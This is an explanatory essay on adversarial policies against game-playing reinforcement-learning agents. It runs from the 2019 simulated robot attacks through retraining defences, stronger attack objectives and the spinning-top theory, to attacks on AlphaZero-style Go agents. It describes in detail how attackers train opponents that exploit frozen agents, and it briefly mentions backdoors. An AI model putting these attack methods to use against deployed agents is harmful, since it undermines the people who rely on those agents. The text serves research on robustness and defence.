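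Most of what an agent tries when it starts training from scratch will not beat a capable victim, and Gleave suspected that there were other adversarial policies his method could not reach.

### Would any frozen agent lose?

A sceptic could still find these failures unremarkable, because perhaps any agent that could not learn from its mistakes would lose to an adversary with 20 million steps to practise against it. Gleave had some sympathy for the victims. He told Filan that if someone could give him retrograde amnesia and keep playing chess against him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something incredibly stupid.

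The objection that any fixed policy can be exploited is not literally true, because an equilibrium policy gives an opponent nothing to exploit. The poker program Cepheus comes very close to this in limit hold'em. Gleave and colleagues answer the charge that their result is unsurprising by noting that the victims were trained through self-play, which is supposed to reduce exploitability, and that developers had used the same type of training for systems that play against people.

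Practically every agent in a complicated game falls short of equilibrium, so the sceptic is right that some opponent can beat it. The important questions are how hard that opponent is to find and how it behaves.

The five adversaries trained against each victim used 100 million steps in total, or between 7% and 15% of the victim's training, not counting the search for good settings. The victim also had a harder task, since it had to learn to run or kick while the adversary could win from the ground. Even so, the attack took far less training than a strong all-round player would need.

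The runner's losses point to a weakness in the runner rather than superb blocking by the adversary, which a competent runner should beat easily. The masked runner, which could not see the adversary, beat it 99% of the time. An adversarial goalkeeper can be beaten in a similar way. Gleave told Filan that a kicker that cannot see can do pretty well by shooting in a random direction, because the goalkeeper is not trying to block the ball.

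This reply is weaker for the humanoid wrestlers, because kneeling in the middle of the ring is odd but stable, and no experiment showed that a competent wrestler would easily beat a kneeling opponent.

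## Defences and stronger attacks from 2020 on

If a runner falls over because it has never met a blocker lying on the ground, practice against that blocker should help. Gleave and colleagues tested this in You Shall Not Pass by further training two copies of the runner. One played only the adversary, while the other played either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. Both learned to counter the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%.

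The copy that played only the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The copy that practised against both kept most of its skill, although the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner. (Elsewhere in the paper the two starting figures are 86% and 47%.) Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner had relied on features that help against a normal blocker but are easy for an adversary to manipulate. That fits the 9-point loss, but so does the simpler explanation that the runner had to divide its practice between two very different opponents.

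### New adversaries after retraining

Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries from scratch against the retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, so the defence did not reduce the win rate of an attacker who could train again. They also beat the original runner.

Gleave and colleagues still saw partial progress, because the new adversaries won in a different way. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. The researchers concluded that retraining had protected the runner from being confused, so the attacker had to interfere with it physically. They thought a larger version of the defence might work, with new opponents continually joining the pool and each agent training for a long time against a fixed opponent.

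Tripping the runner is closer to blocking than curling up at a distance is. But a competent runner would go round a body on the ground, so a runner that trips over one still has a weakness. Repeating the masking experiment with the new adversaries would help show how much of their success came from contact and how much from what the runner saw.

Further rounds of training on the same runner give some reason for doubt. When the runner and one adversary take turns training, the advantage shifts back and forth between them. Adding the normal blocker to the runner's training makes the results more stable, but when the runner faces the blocker and five adversaries, it usually ends up losing, perhaps because a network of the same size now has to handle six opponents. Giving each side longer turns does not reliably make the runner more robust. Some of the new adversaries do the splits, and some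 drop onto their backs. Many trip the runner, but others still win without touching it.

### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a larger pool of opponents in two simpler games. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against a fixed protagonist, then the protagonist trained against all the fixed opponents, alternating in this way throughout training. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist, so training the protagonist for $T$ steps took $(n+1)T$ steps in total.

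One of the games was laser tag, which Czempin and Gleave made zero-sum by taking a point from any player that was hit. The other was Simple Push, where a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target and an aggressor does not. The aggressor scores by staying close to the target while keeping the defender away from it, so it has to watch the defender to work out which landmark is the target. In both games the victims trained for 25 million steps and the adversaries for up to 50 million.

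The standard attack failed in the basic version of Simple Push. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other a meaningless token. The tokens had no effect on movement or reward, so an ideal player would ignore them. With 50 or more possible tokens, the attack succeeded. This suggests that an attack is easier when the attacker controls more of the victim's input. It is clearer evidence than the comparison between ants and humanoids, because the game itself stayed the same.

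The attack was much stronger when the adversary played the defender. After 25 million steps, an adversarial defender scored almost twice as much as the normal one, while an adversarial aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match the normal aggressor. Czempin and Gleave suspect this is because the defender knows something the aggressor needs to find out, so it can mislead the aggressor by how it moves.

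In laser tag, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to start beating a victim trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many against a victim trained with 80 opponents. This is a real improvement, but it took far more training than the attack did. The population trained for about 2 billion steps in total, while the attacker still needed fewer than 30 million.

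The adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, their average score fell after 20 million steps, so the self-play victims looked more robust by the end. Czempin and Gleave attribute this drop to unstable training of the adversaries. The drop would not protect victims in practice, because an attacker can save copies of the adversary during training and use the best one.

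Population training worked better in Simple Push. Two opponents were enough, and using 16 made no clear difference. An adversary had to train for at least as many steps as the victim to gain an advantage, and even with twice as many its advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, rather than on the number of inputs. If so, the amount of training needed to protect an agent in a complicated game is hard to predict from these two games.

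They argue that the extra computation may still be worthwhile when the developer can limit how often an attacker plays the victim. But they tried only the 2019 attack, and other researchers had already developed stronger ones.

### Rewarding the adversary for changing the victim's behaviour

The 2019 adversary received a reward for winning and had to discover for itself that disturbing the victim was a good way to win. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the disturbance directly. They trained one network to imitate the victim and another to predict what would happen next in the game. With these they could estimate how far an action by the adversary would change the victim's next action. The adversary then maximised

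$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{ad}},$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective of the original attack, $L_{\text{ad}}$ measures the change in the victim's action, and $\lambda$ is a weight that varies from moment to moment.

To set the weight, Wu and colleagues compared two predictions of the victim's action. One used the victim's whole observation, and the other used only the part that describes the adversary, with more influential inputs counting for more. The weight is $\lambda = 1/(1+I)$, where $I$ is the largest difference between the two predictions. It is 1 when the predictions agree, which means the victim is reacting mainly to the adversary, and falls to 0.2 when they differ by 4. The adversary therefore concentrates on moments when the victim is reacting mainly to it. The attacker must know what the victim observes, but not the parameters of its network.

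In You Shall Not Pass, the new adversaries won about 60% of games on average, compared with 50% for the 2019 method. In a simulated game of Pong, they won 100%, compared with 90%. The new method also reached a 50% win rate in You Shall Not Pass faster, in about 11 million steps instead of 20 million. The variable weight mattered, since a constant one gave no improvement over the 2019 method and a random one did worse.

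The 50% baseline is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in starting conditions. They also averaged eight training runs, while the earlier figure was the best of five. Their result therefore shows an improvement in the typical run. An attacker who can train several times and keep the best run may benefit much less from it.

### Dropping the zero-sum assumption

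Guo and colleagues changed the objective in a different way. In a zero-sum game, an adversary that maximises its own reward automatically minimises the victim's. Many games that researchers use for training do not quite work like this. Both wrestlers lose 1000 points for a draw, for example, and StarCraft agents may earn rewards for gathering resources, which does their opponent no immediate harm. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the adversary to maximise

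$$V^\alpha - V^\nu,$$

where $V^\alpha$ is the total reward that the adversary can expect and $V^\nu$ is the victim's.

Suppose one action would earn the adversary 1 point and leave the victim unaffected, while another would earn it half a point and cost the victim 2. Under the 2019 method, the adversary learns to take the first action, because only its own reward counts. Under the new method, it learns to take the second, which widens the gap between its reward and the victim's by 2.5 points instead of 1. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods have the same goal in a strictly zero-sum game, where $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$ and the difference is therefore $2V^\alpha$. The new method also requires the attacker to know the victim's rewards during training, but not the victim's observations.

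The biggest gain came in StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games and the 2019 method's adversary won 31%. But the new adversary may not have won by confusing the victim. When Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the victim, the victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the older adversary but only 24% against the new one. The new adversary may have been much better at StarCraft, or have found a tactic that works whether or not the victim can see its opponent.

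In Sumo Ants, the new method produced an adversary that exploited a loophole in the rules. Guo and colleagues kept the original rule, which counts a fall before any contact as a draw, so their adversary learned to jump out of the ring at once. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games, and hiding it from the victim made almost no difference. This tactic stops the victim from winning but does not reveal any flaw in how the victim wrestles.

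### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, kept Guo and colleagues' objective and gave the adversary forecasts of what the victim would do next. A network that learned to imitate the victim while the adversary was training produced these forecasts. In the stronger version, this network was also trained to reduce the adversary's reward, so the adversary practised with forecasts from a slightly tougher version of the victim.

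Bui and colleagues compared the methods on the four robot games, running 1000 games for each result. The table shows the percentage of games each opponent won against the original victim. For the sumo games, the figures in brackets include draws.

| Game | Normal opponent | 2019 method | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
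| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

The new method clearly helped in Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, but not in You Shall Not Pass. Even in Sumo Humans, much of the improvement came from turning draws into wins. The victim already failed to win 61% of the time against the 2019 method, compared with 87% against the new one. In Sumo Ants the adversaries mostly played for draws, as Guo and colleagues had found.

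Bui and colleagues also blindfolded the adversaries, whereas Gleave and colleagues had blindfolded the victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate dropped from 38% to 1% when it could not see the runner. The win rate of the 2019 method's adversary dropped only from 56% to 48%, and those of adversaries from the newer methods hardly changed. These adversaries seem to win with a routine that barely depends on what the runner does.

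In Sumo Humans, by contrast, the new adversary still won 66% of games without sight of the victim, while the 2019 adversary won none and Guo and colleagues' adversary won 1%. The new adversary was not completely blind, because it still received forecasts of the victim's moves, and these evidently helped. In Kick and Defend, every goalkeeper, including the normal one, had exactly the same results with and without the blindfold, so it is doubtful that the blindfold worked in that game.

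### Retraining against the stronger attacks

Stronger adversaries might also be better training partners. Wu and colleagues retrained the runner using only games against their adversary, and it then beat that adversary more than 95% of the time. But it won only 16% of games against a normal blocker, while the original runner had won about half. Including games against normal opponents in the retraining largely avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues' retrained runner won 59% of games against a normal blocker, compared with 60% before, and avoided defeat in 93% of games against their adversary.

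The choice of adversary made a large difference in StarCraft. The table shows how often two retrained agents won or drew.

| Retrained StarCraft agent | Against the 2019 method's adversary | Against Guo and colleagues' adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practised against the 2019 method's adversary | 87% | 4% |
| Practised against Guo and colleagues' adversary | 99% | 89% |

Training against the weaker attack gave almost no protection from the stronger one. Bui and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in You Shall Not Pass. A runner trained against the 2019 method's adversary won 46% of games against their new adversary, compared with 88% for a runner trained against the new adversary itself.

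All of these tests used adversaries trained against the original victims. As Czempin and Gleave point out, Guo and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the retrained victim, which is how Gleave and colleagues had broken their own defence. Bui and colleagues' tests have the same gap. A retrained agent that wins 88% of its games against a known adversary could still lose most of its games against a new one. Developers later faced the same problem when they retrained Go programs.

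### Boxing robots and other recent work

By 2026, robotics researchers were training humanoids to box and running the trained policies on real robots. In *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the robots first learn to copy the movements of professional boxers, then learn tactics through a version of Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious play. In simulation, the resulting boxer won more often than boxers trained with the other methods Yin and colleagues tested, and it kept its balance much better than agents that learned to control their joints directly.

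A few months later, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) described a system in *X-Box* that won 97.6% of more than 16,000 simulated bouts against RoboStriker. They trained populations of boxers using the approach Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017. In each round of training, the program calculates how often every boxer in the populations beats every other and uses the results to choose a mixture of opponents. It then freezes those opponents, trains an approximate best response to them and adds that response to the population. The finished system also ran on two models of physical robot without falling.

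This is a striking defeat for a program that had recently been among the best, but it does not measure how exploitable either boxer is. X-Box trained against its own population, so it may have won simply because it is the better boxer. Finding its weaknesses would require freezing it and training a new opponent against it.

The design may also prevent training from exposing weaknesses. Every X-Box boxer chooses from 17 commands: standing still, four steps, six punches, two turns and four dodges. None of these commands makes a boxer lie down, so no opponent in the population could have discovered the tactic that beat the 2019 runner. AlphaStar's exploiters were similarly restricted because their training kept them close to human play. An attacker who controlled a robot's joints directly would not have this limit. However, X-Box's tactical network takes in only 15 numbers about the opponent's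 position, compared with 24 for the humanoid wrestlers of 2019, which may give an attacker fewer inputs to manipulate.

Rankings among these boxers are still unsettled. *HoloBoxing* (2026) describes a league of six frozen programs in which a boxer trained for seven minutes on a single graphics processor won four of its ten bouts against RoboStriker. Ten bouts is a very small sample, and RoboStriker had no chance to adapt to the league's arena.

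Other researchers have used adversaries to make a single robot steadier. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a humanoid's movements against an attacker that tries to make it fail. Much like Guo and colleagues' adversary, the attacker maximises the difference between its own expected reward and the robot's. The paper avoids a strictly zero-sum contest because the attacker may stop improving, leaving the robot able to resist only a weak attacker.

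*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack through bystanders, agents that share the victim's environment but do not compete with it. Retraining the victim against three such agents did not provide a good defence, even though its developers knew how many there were. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player zero-sum games, worked against a single attacker competing directly with the victim, but its theory does not cover several bystanders.

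The 2017 robot games are also still in use. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses them to test a defence against *backdoors*. A backdoor attack, unlike an adversarial policy, requires someone to tamper with the agent beforehand so that a particular movement by its opponent makes it fail.

### How good the victims were

The victims in all of this work were not very good at their games, which limits what we can learn from it about strong agents. The kickers often failed to score against a goalkeeper that lay still. Guo and colleagues' kicker won only 12% of its games against a normal goalkeeper, both before and after retraining. The runner beat a normal blocker only slightly more often than it lost.

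Some victims also became much better at beating normal opponents after a little retraining. Bui and colleagues' method raised the runner's win rate against the normal blocker from 62% to 72%, and the kicker's against the normal goalkeeper from 71% to 87%. The retraining took about 10 million steps, roughly 1% of the victims' original training. Part of this gain may be specialisation, because the victims retrained against the same normal opponents used in the test. In StarCraft, the win rate of Guo and colleagues' victim against a normal opponent rose from 46% to 83%, so the victim had been far from optimal play before retraining.

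A superhuman Go program is far more skilled than the clumsy simulated kicker, and it looks ahead before every move, which none of these robots did. The kicker's falls are therefore weak evidence that such a program has a comparable weakness. Greater skill might remove failures of this kind or only make them harder to find.

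## The 2020 debate on whether superhuman agents would have such weaknesses

In December 2020 Gleave told Filan that the robots his team had attacked were pretty good kickers but were "not about to win the World Cup". He said it was still an open question whether the same kind of attack would beat something like AlphaGo. His own argument about self-play suggested that it would. But the robots might have lost because they were mediocre, and a theory that DeepMind researchers proposed that year gave some reason to expect fewer such weaknesses in stronger players.

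### Too many opponents to practise against

Gleave argued that self-play cannot cover every observation an agent might face if an opponent controls enough of what the agent observes. The agent's network will probably generalise badly to some of the observations missing from training, and an adversary can learn to produce those. Gleave applied this argument to self-play in general and named AlphaGo and AlphaStar as examples. He did not think the problem was specific to deep networks, and he doubted that anyone could eliminate it without a lot of computation.

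A Go program that played a billion games of 300 moves would see at most 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> of the game's roughly 10<sup>170</sup> positions, which leaves plenty of room for gaps. These numbers alone don't show that the program is exploitable, because every strong Go player has seen almost none of the possible positions and copes by generalising. The program would also have to generalise badly enough to lose games, and an attacker would have to find those failures and reach them with legal moves. Experiments had shown both only in robots.

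Filan gave an example from his own Go playing. He is not an expert, and he loses points when someone plays a move that resembles a standard opening but needs a very different reply. Gleave thought this was a good intuition for how a trained agent can apply a rule of thumb too broadly.

Ordinary testing might not find such positions. Gleave told MIT Technology Review that developers test an image classifier on different pictures from those it was trained on, but typically train and test a reinforcement learning agent in the same environment. He told Filan that developers could at least train several agents from different random seeds and look for cycles among them. Any cycles would be a reason for concern, but finding none would not rule out weaknesses, because these agents cover only a small part of what an opponent might do.

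Gleave also told Filan about a more hopeful view, held by some people whose opinions he respected, that adversarial examples (slightly altered images that fool classifiers) would disappear once classifiers were as accurate as people on natural images. People do not seem to suffer from them much. Filan objected that classifiers had already reached human accuracy. Gleave replied that they had on ImageNet, a standard collection of test images, but not on the full range of photos people might take with a phone. If the hopeful view also holds for games, a superhuman agent should be hard to exploit. Gleave added that evolution may have trained people against adversaries such as camouflaged prey, in which case human robustness may not come from accuracy alone.

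### Why a stronger player might have fewer weaknesses

Self-play can repair some errors by itself. AlphaGo had what its developers called delusions, described in Communications of the ACM as persistent holes in its evaluation of a play. In the Chess.com article *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver argued that a complex system can only get rid of its errors if it can correct them itself, so the way to correct delusions was more reinforcement learning. This is a good argument for errors that the agent's own games expose, but it does not cover errors that neither copy of the agent ever exploits.

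Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued more generally in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that people enjoy games with two features. Practice has to improve a player's results, so that a better player usually beats a worse one. There also have to be many styles of play at a similar level, each with its own strengths and weaknesses, so that equally skilled players can still have lopsided records against each other.

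They then pictured all of a game's strategies arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top. The width at each height represents how much non-transitivity there is among strategies of that strength. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre, so the shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top. Near the upper tip, the result of a game depends mostly on skill and hardly at all on style.

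The spinning-top theory offers a simple explanation for the robots' failures. The kicker and the runner were mediocre players, and the theory predicts that cycles are common at that level. A superhuman Go program would be much nearer the tip, where cycles should be rarer, so an opponent that beats it should be hard to find unless it is a better player. Gleave's team had noticed the connection. In the slides of a talk, they placed the spinning-top paper directly between the question of why self-play is vulnerable and a proposal to attack state-of-the-art systems, with chess and Go among the suggested targets.

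### A cycle of 2<sup>1000</sup> Go strategies

Czarnecki and colleagues' proof concerns the wide middle of the spinning top. In their analysis, a strategy is a complete plan with no randomness, and two strategies play each other twice, once from each side. They call a game *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Rock-paper-scissors has $n = 0$, because each player moves only once and the result is then decided. Tic-tac-toe has $n = 5.58$.

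Their theorem says that such a game contains every possible pattern of results among $\lfloor 2^n \rfloor$ strategies. Take any table $P$ whose entries are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with $P_{ij} = -P_{ji}$. Then there are strategies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that

$$\text{sign}\, f(\pi_i, \pi_j) = P_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i, j,$$

where $f$ is the result of a match. For tic-tac-toe this means any pattern among 47 strategies.

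The proof constructs strategies that play to a prearranged result. Each strategy has a number and a copy of a table showing which numbers beat which. Each player encodes its number in its early moves, reads its opponent's number and looks up who is supposed to win. Both then play to produce that result. Three strategies can recreate rock-paper-scissors inside a larger game using only a table in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. When strategies 1 and 2 recognise each other, strategy 2 deliberately loses.

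In Go, Czarnecki and colleagues give each player 180 points on its own half of the board and leave the centre empty. The players fill their halves one stone at a time, and the order in which a player places its stones is the code. There are $180!$ possible orders, and

$$\log_2(180!) = \sum_{i=1}^{180} \log_2 i \approx 1094,$$

so each player can send more than 1000 bits. After 360 moves, Black either resigns or takes the centre point and wins, depending on what the table requires. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, about 10<sup>301</sup>, each of which beats the next until the last one beats the first. Video games allow even longer cycles. If two players can make 60 harmless movements a second for ten minutes, each can send 36,000 bits.

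In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (NeurIPS 2020), Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies behind their theorem, which fill half the board in a coded order and then resign on cue, are very weak and that people are unlikely to play them. In the conference's published reviews, one reviewer objected that almost any game with a sequence of moves would have the cycles it describes, including one with random results, so the theorem could not explain what makes a game interesting to people. The same reviewer noted that the paper had no theory of how large the cycles are at different levels of skill. The theorem therefore does not support the narrow tip of the spinning top, which is the part that matters most for superhuman agents.

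It doesn't rule out cycles near the tip either. Gleave gave the example of a nearly optimal player that resigns when it recognises one particular opponent. This is the same trick as in the proof, except that the player is excellent against everyone else. Gleave told Filan that non-transitivity depends on the class of policies as well as on the game. A class that includes every possible strategy includes a huge number of excellent players with one absurd weakness each, so it is more useful to ask how often training produces such a player.

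### Layers and clusters

To study the rest of the top, Czarnecki and colleagues define a *layered* game, in which strategies are divided into layers $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_k$. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. The layers grow in size from the highest layer down to the widest one, then shrink.

In a layered game, training against a limited number of opponents can work. If the program keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats them all, the new strategy cannot come from a lower layer than the best one present. If the program keeps at least as many strategies as the relevant layer contains, it cannot cycle within that layer forever and must eventually move up. Layers close to the tip contain few strategies, so a few opponents are enough there. This might explain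 how AlphaZero became so strong without anything like AlphaStar's league. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search also helps, because it makes an agent strong from the start and rules out many weak strategies.

Real games do not divide so neatly, so the paper introduces *Nash clustering*. The method takes a set of strategies and a table of their results against each other, then finds a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one strategy from the set. If there are several equilibria, it chooses the one that spreads its probability most evenly. The strategies that the equilibrium uses form the first cluster. The method then removes them and repeats with the rest until none are left. The size of each cluster measures non-transitivity at that level.

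For example, take five players: a champion, three club players and a beginner. The champion beats everyone. The club players beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and all of them beat the beginner. The first equilibrium consists of the champion alone. With the champion removed, the next equilibrium gives each club player a probability of one third. Removing the club players leaves only the beginner. The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, which form a small spinning top.

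Now add an adversary that beats the champion and loses to everyone else, including the beginner. The champion is no longer a safe choice. The new equilibrium picks the champion a third of the time, the adversary a third of the time, and each club player a ninth of the time. Scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the champion averages

$$\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

against this mixture, because it beats the club players and loses to the adversary. The adversary and the club players also average zero. The beginner averages −1/3, so the equilibrium leaves it out.

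| Players in the set | First cluster | Second cluster | Third cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | Champion | Three club players | Beginner |
| With the adversary | Champion, adversary, three club players | Beginner | None |

Adding one player has made the narrow tip the widest part. That player wins only one of its five matches, the same number as the beginner, so a table of average results would put it at the bottom. Someone looking for the champion's likely rivals would probably have left it out. A strictly layered game can't contain such a player, at least when the champion is in a higher layer, because players in a lower layer never beat those in a higher one.

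### Evidence from nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues then looked for the spinning top in samples of strategies from nine games. Eight were tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3 × 3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used the 900 agents in AlphaStar's league.

For each board game, the researchers built 2000 players. Most used a conventional search that looked between zero and nine moves ahead, and 150 used Monte Carlo tree search with 10, 100 or 1000 simulations. Each type had 50 versions with different random seeds, which made them behave differently. To fill the lower part of the spinning top, the researchers made 900 of the players search for ways to lose. After playing every pair against each other and removing players with identical results, they had about 1000 players left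 for a typical game.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest among players of medium strength and smaller towards both extremes. Games designed for studying theory had different patterns; in one version of Colonel Blotto, for instance, clusters kept growing as the players got stronger. The team also simulated training by starting with a group of the weakest players in each sample and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the current group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies, but groups above some critical size reached the best players in almost every experiment.

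This is reasonable evidence about the players in the samples, but extending it to superhuman agents is a much larger step. A search nine moves deep can reach the end of any game of tic-tac-toe, so the best players in that sample may be close to perfect and have little left to exploit. A superhuman agent at Go on a 19 × 19 board only has to be better than people, who may be far from perfect themselves. Nobody knew how far below the tip of the spinning top AlphaGo was. Czarnecki and colleagues placed well-known systems on it by assuming that each project had produced approximately the best agents possible, and an attack would test that assumption.

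The other difficulty is that the sampled players may not be representative. Tic-tac-toe has up to about 10<sup>567</sup> strategies, and the researchers did not claim that the 2000 they sampled represented them evenly. None of the players in the eight board games had learned to beat a particular opponent. The AlphaStar sample did include such players, called exploiters, and they took part in almost all of the rock-paper-scissors cycles that AlphaStar's developers counted. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that this sample is heavily skewed, and that it shows the structure of AlphaStar's training, and not necessarily that of StarCraft.

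Even the shape may partly come from how many strategies there are at each level. The NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a table with random winners would produce the same curve. Czarnecki and colleagues' appendix analyses something close to this, a game with results

$$f(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{ij} - W_{ji}) + S_i - S_j,$$

where $S_i$ is a strategy's skill and the $W$ terms are luck in the pairing, all drawn from bell curves centred on zero. Clusters are largest around average skill, simply because most strategies are there. The researchers present this as a model of real games, and it may be a good one. But it means that a wide middle need not reflect anything special about mediocre play.

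NeurIPS's final assessment called the paper borderline and accepted it because its new perspective might start interesting discussions.

### Human chess games

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using more than a billion game records from two online chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sorted players into narrow bands by Elo rating and treated each band as one strategy. They scored each pair of bands by averaging the results of their games with each colour, then applied Nash clustering to the resulting table. They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the bands.

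Both measures peaked between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both sites. Most players' ratings are in this range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that so many people may get stuck there because they have to learn answers to many different styles before they can improve. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with non-transitivity fading above and below the middle ratings.

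A rating band is a strange kind of strategy, however. Thousands of people with different styles may share a band, and averaging their results hides the mismatches between them. Some pairs of bands had no games at all. For these, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo ratings predict, $2p - 1$, with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_a - r_b)/400}}.$$

A 200-point advantage, for example, gives $p = 0.76$ and a score of 0.52. Since the higher-rated band always wins under this formula, the filled-in results can't form a cycle by themselves. Missing games are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so some of the narrowing at the top may come from the formula rather than from actual games.

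The study also includes no adversaries. Strong players on Lichess face opponents of roughly equal strength who are trying to win against everyone, and no opponent can practice millions of times against a player who never learns. The results suggest that ordinary differences in style matter less among strong players, but they don't show how those players would do against someone trained to beat them.

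### From few cycles to few weaknesses

Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat them. They mention the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five and the exploiters in AlphaStar's training. They do not claim that superhuman agents are safe from exploitation, and they conclude that cycles may cause much more trouble for learning algorithms than for human players.

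Their theory also compares strategies of similar strength, while the adversary that beat the runner was far weaker overall. It could not stand up and would lose to many opponents that the runner beats, so cycles of this kind connect the upper part of the spinning top with the lower part. A narrow tip means that a strong agent has few rivals at its own level whose styles give it trouble, but we can infer little from it about how many very weak players could beat that agent with one trick.

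The robot games had also looked safe from adversarial policies. Professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, as Gleave and colleagues point out, so the simulated versions seemed transitive too. Gleave told Filan that before the project he would have guessed that a penalty shoot-out was mostly transitive. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) still described chess, shogi and Go as games people consider mostly transitive, in contrast to StarCraft II. That judgement is based on results between players who are trying to play well.

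Judging by the evidence available in 2020, the spinning top hypothesis plausibly explained why modest self-play can produce very strong agents, but it gave little reason to think that those agents would have no weaknesses left.

### Looking ahead before moving

On whether superhuman agents would have such weaknesses, Gleave suspected that the answer would "still be yes" for a neural network alone. He expected an attack to be much harder if the agent also used Monte Carlo tree search, because the attacker would have to fool the network even when it could look ahead to the consequences of a stupid action.

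A network may favor a move that loses a large group of stones six moves later. If the program plays without search, the attacker needs only this one mistake. With search, the program tries the move, follows the likely replies and reaches positions in which the group is nearly or completely lost. If the network evaluates those positions correctly, the program chooses another move. To beat a program that searches, the attacker therefore has to find a mistake that the search does not correct.

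That could happen in at least two ways. The punishment might come 40 moves later, beyond the positions that the search reaches, so the search depends on the network's evaluations of the positions in between. If the same error affects all of them, looking further ahead produces more wrong evaluations. Or the selective search might hardly explore the refuting move. In either case, more simulations should eventually help, but perhaps only with more than the program can practically run.

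Czarnecki and colleagues restricted tic-tac-toe players to searches of a given depth and recalculated how many bits they could exchange. The guaranteed length of a cycle dropped rapidly as the search got deeper. This fits the idea that search removes strange strategies, and the result doesn't depend on sampling. However, the theorem gives only a minimum length, which can fall without the actual cycles getting shorter. The restriction also applied to every player, whereas an attacker can choose an opponent that plays nothing like the victim.

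Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, later gave two hypotheses as reasons for attacking game programs. The first was that adversarial examples might go away in strongly superhuman models, and the second was that thinking ahead, or search, might fix them. These are separate hypotheses, because a network could remain easy to fool at any level of skill while search protected it. Both hypotheses could also be false.

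### Predictions that an attack could test

The two sides disagree about things that an experiment can measure:

1. If self-play leaves gaps whatever the agent's skill, an adversary trained with a small fraction of the victim's computation will beat a top Go program's network in most games when it plays without search. If skill closes the gaps, attacks on that budget will fail.
2. If search protects the victim, the adversary's win rate will fall sharply as the victim runs more simulations, and will be close to zero at superhuman settings. If the search inherits the network's mistakes, the adversary will keep winning at those settings.
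3. If the weaknesses come from gaps in training, an adversary that beats the program will lose to players far weaker than its victim. If there are few cycles near the top, only a strong all-round player will beat it.
4. If weaknesses fade with strength, attackers will need more and more training to beat successively stronger versions of the same program. If they don't, the cost will stay roughly level.
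5. If a few opponents are enough to cover play near the top, a program retrained against known adversaries will also resist new ones. If coverage remains the problem, an attacker who trains again will find another way to win.

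## Learned best responses against AlphaZero-style chess and Go agents, 2020 to 2022

DeepMind had built AlphaZero, so its researchers could train new agents of the same type and attack them. Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, did this in a 2020 preprint and a 2022 conference paper with almost the same title. In both, they trained an adversary against a frozen agent, but the two papers report different experiments on chess and Go.

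| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 preprint | The adversary beat a version of the agent from 50,000 steps into its training, but none from 100,000 steps or later | The adversary beat the agent at every search setting tried, by leading it to pass in a losing position |
| 2022 paper | The adversary played only against an opponent that moves at random | The adversary won about 20% and 40% of games against two agents using 800 simulations, and far more after training in stages |

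Neither paper shows a learned adversary beating a chess agent from late in its training. All the evidence that late-training agents can lose to such adversaries comes from Go.

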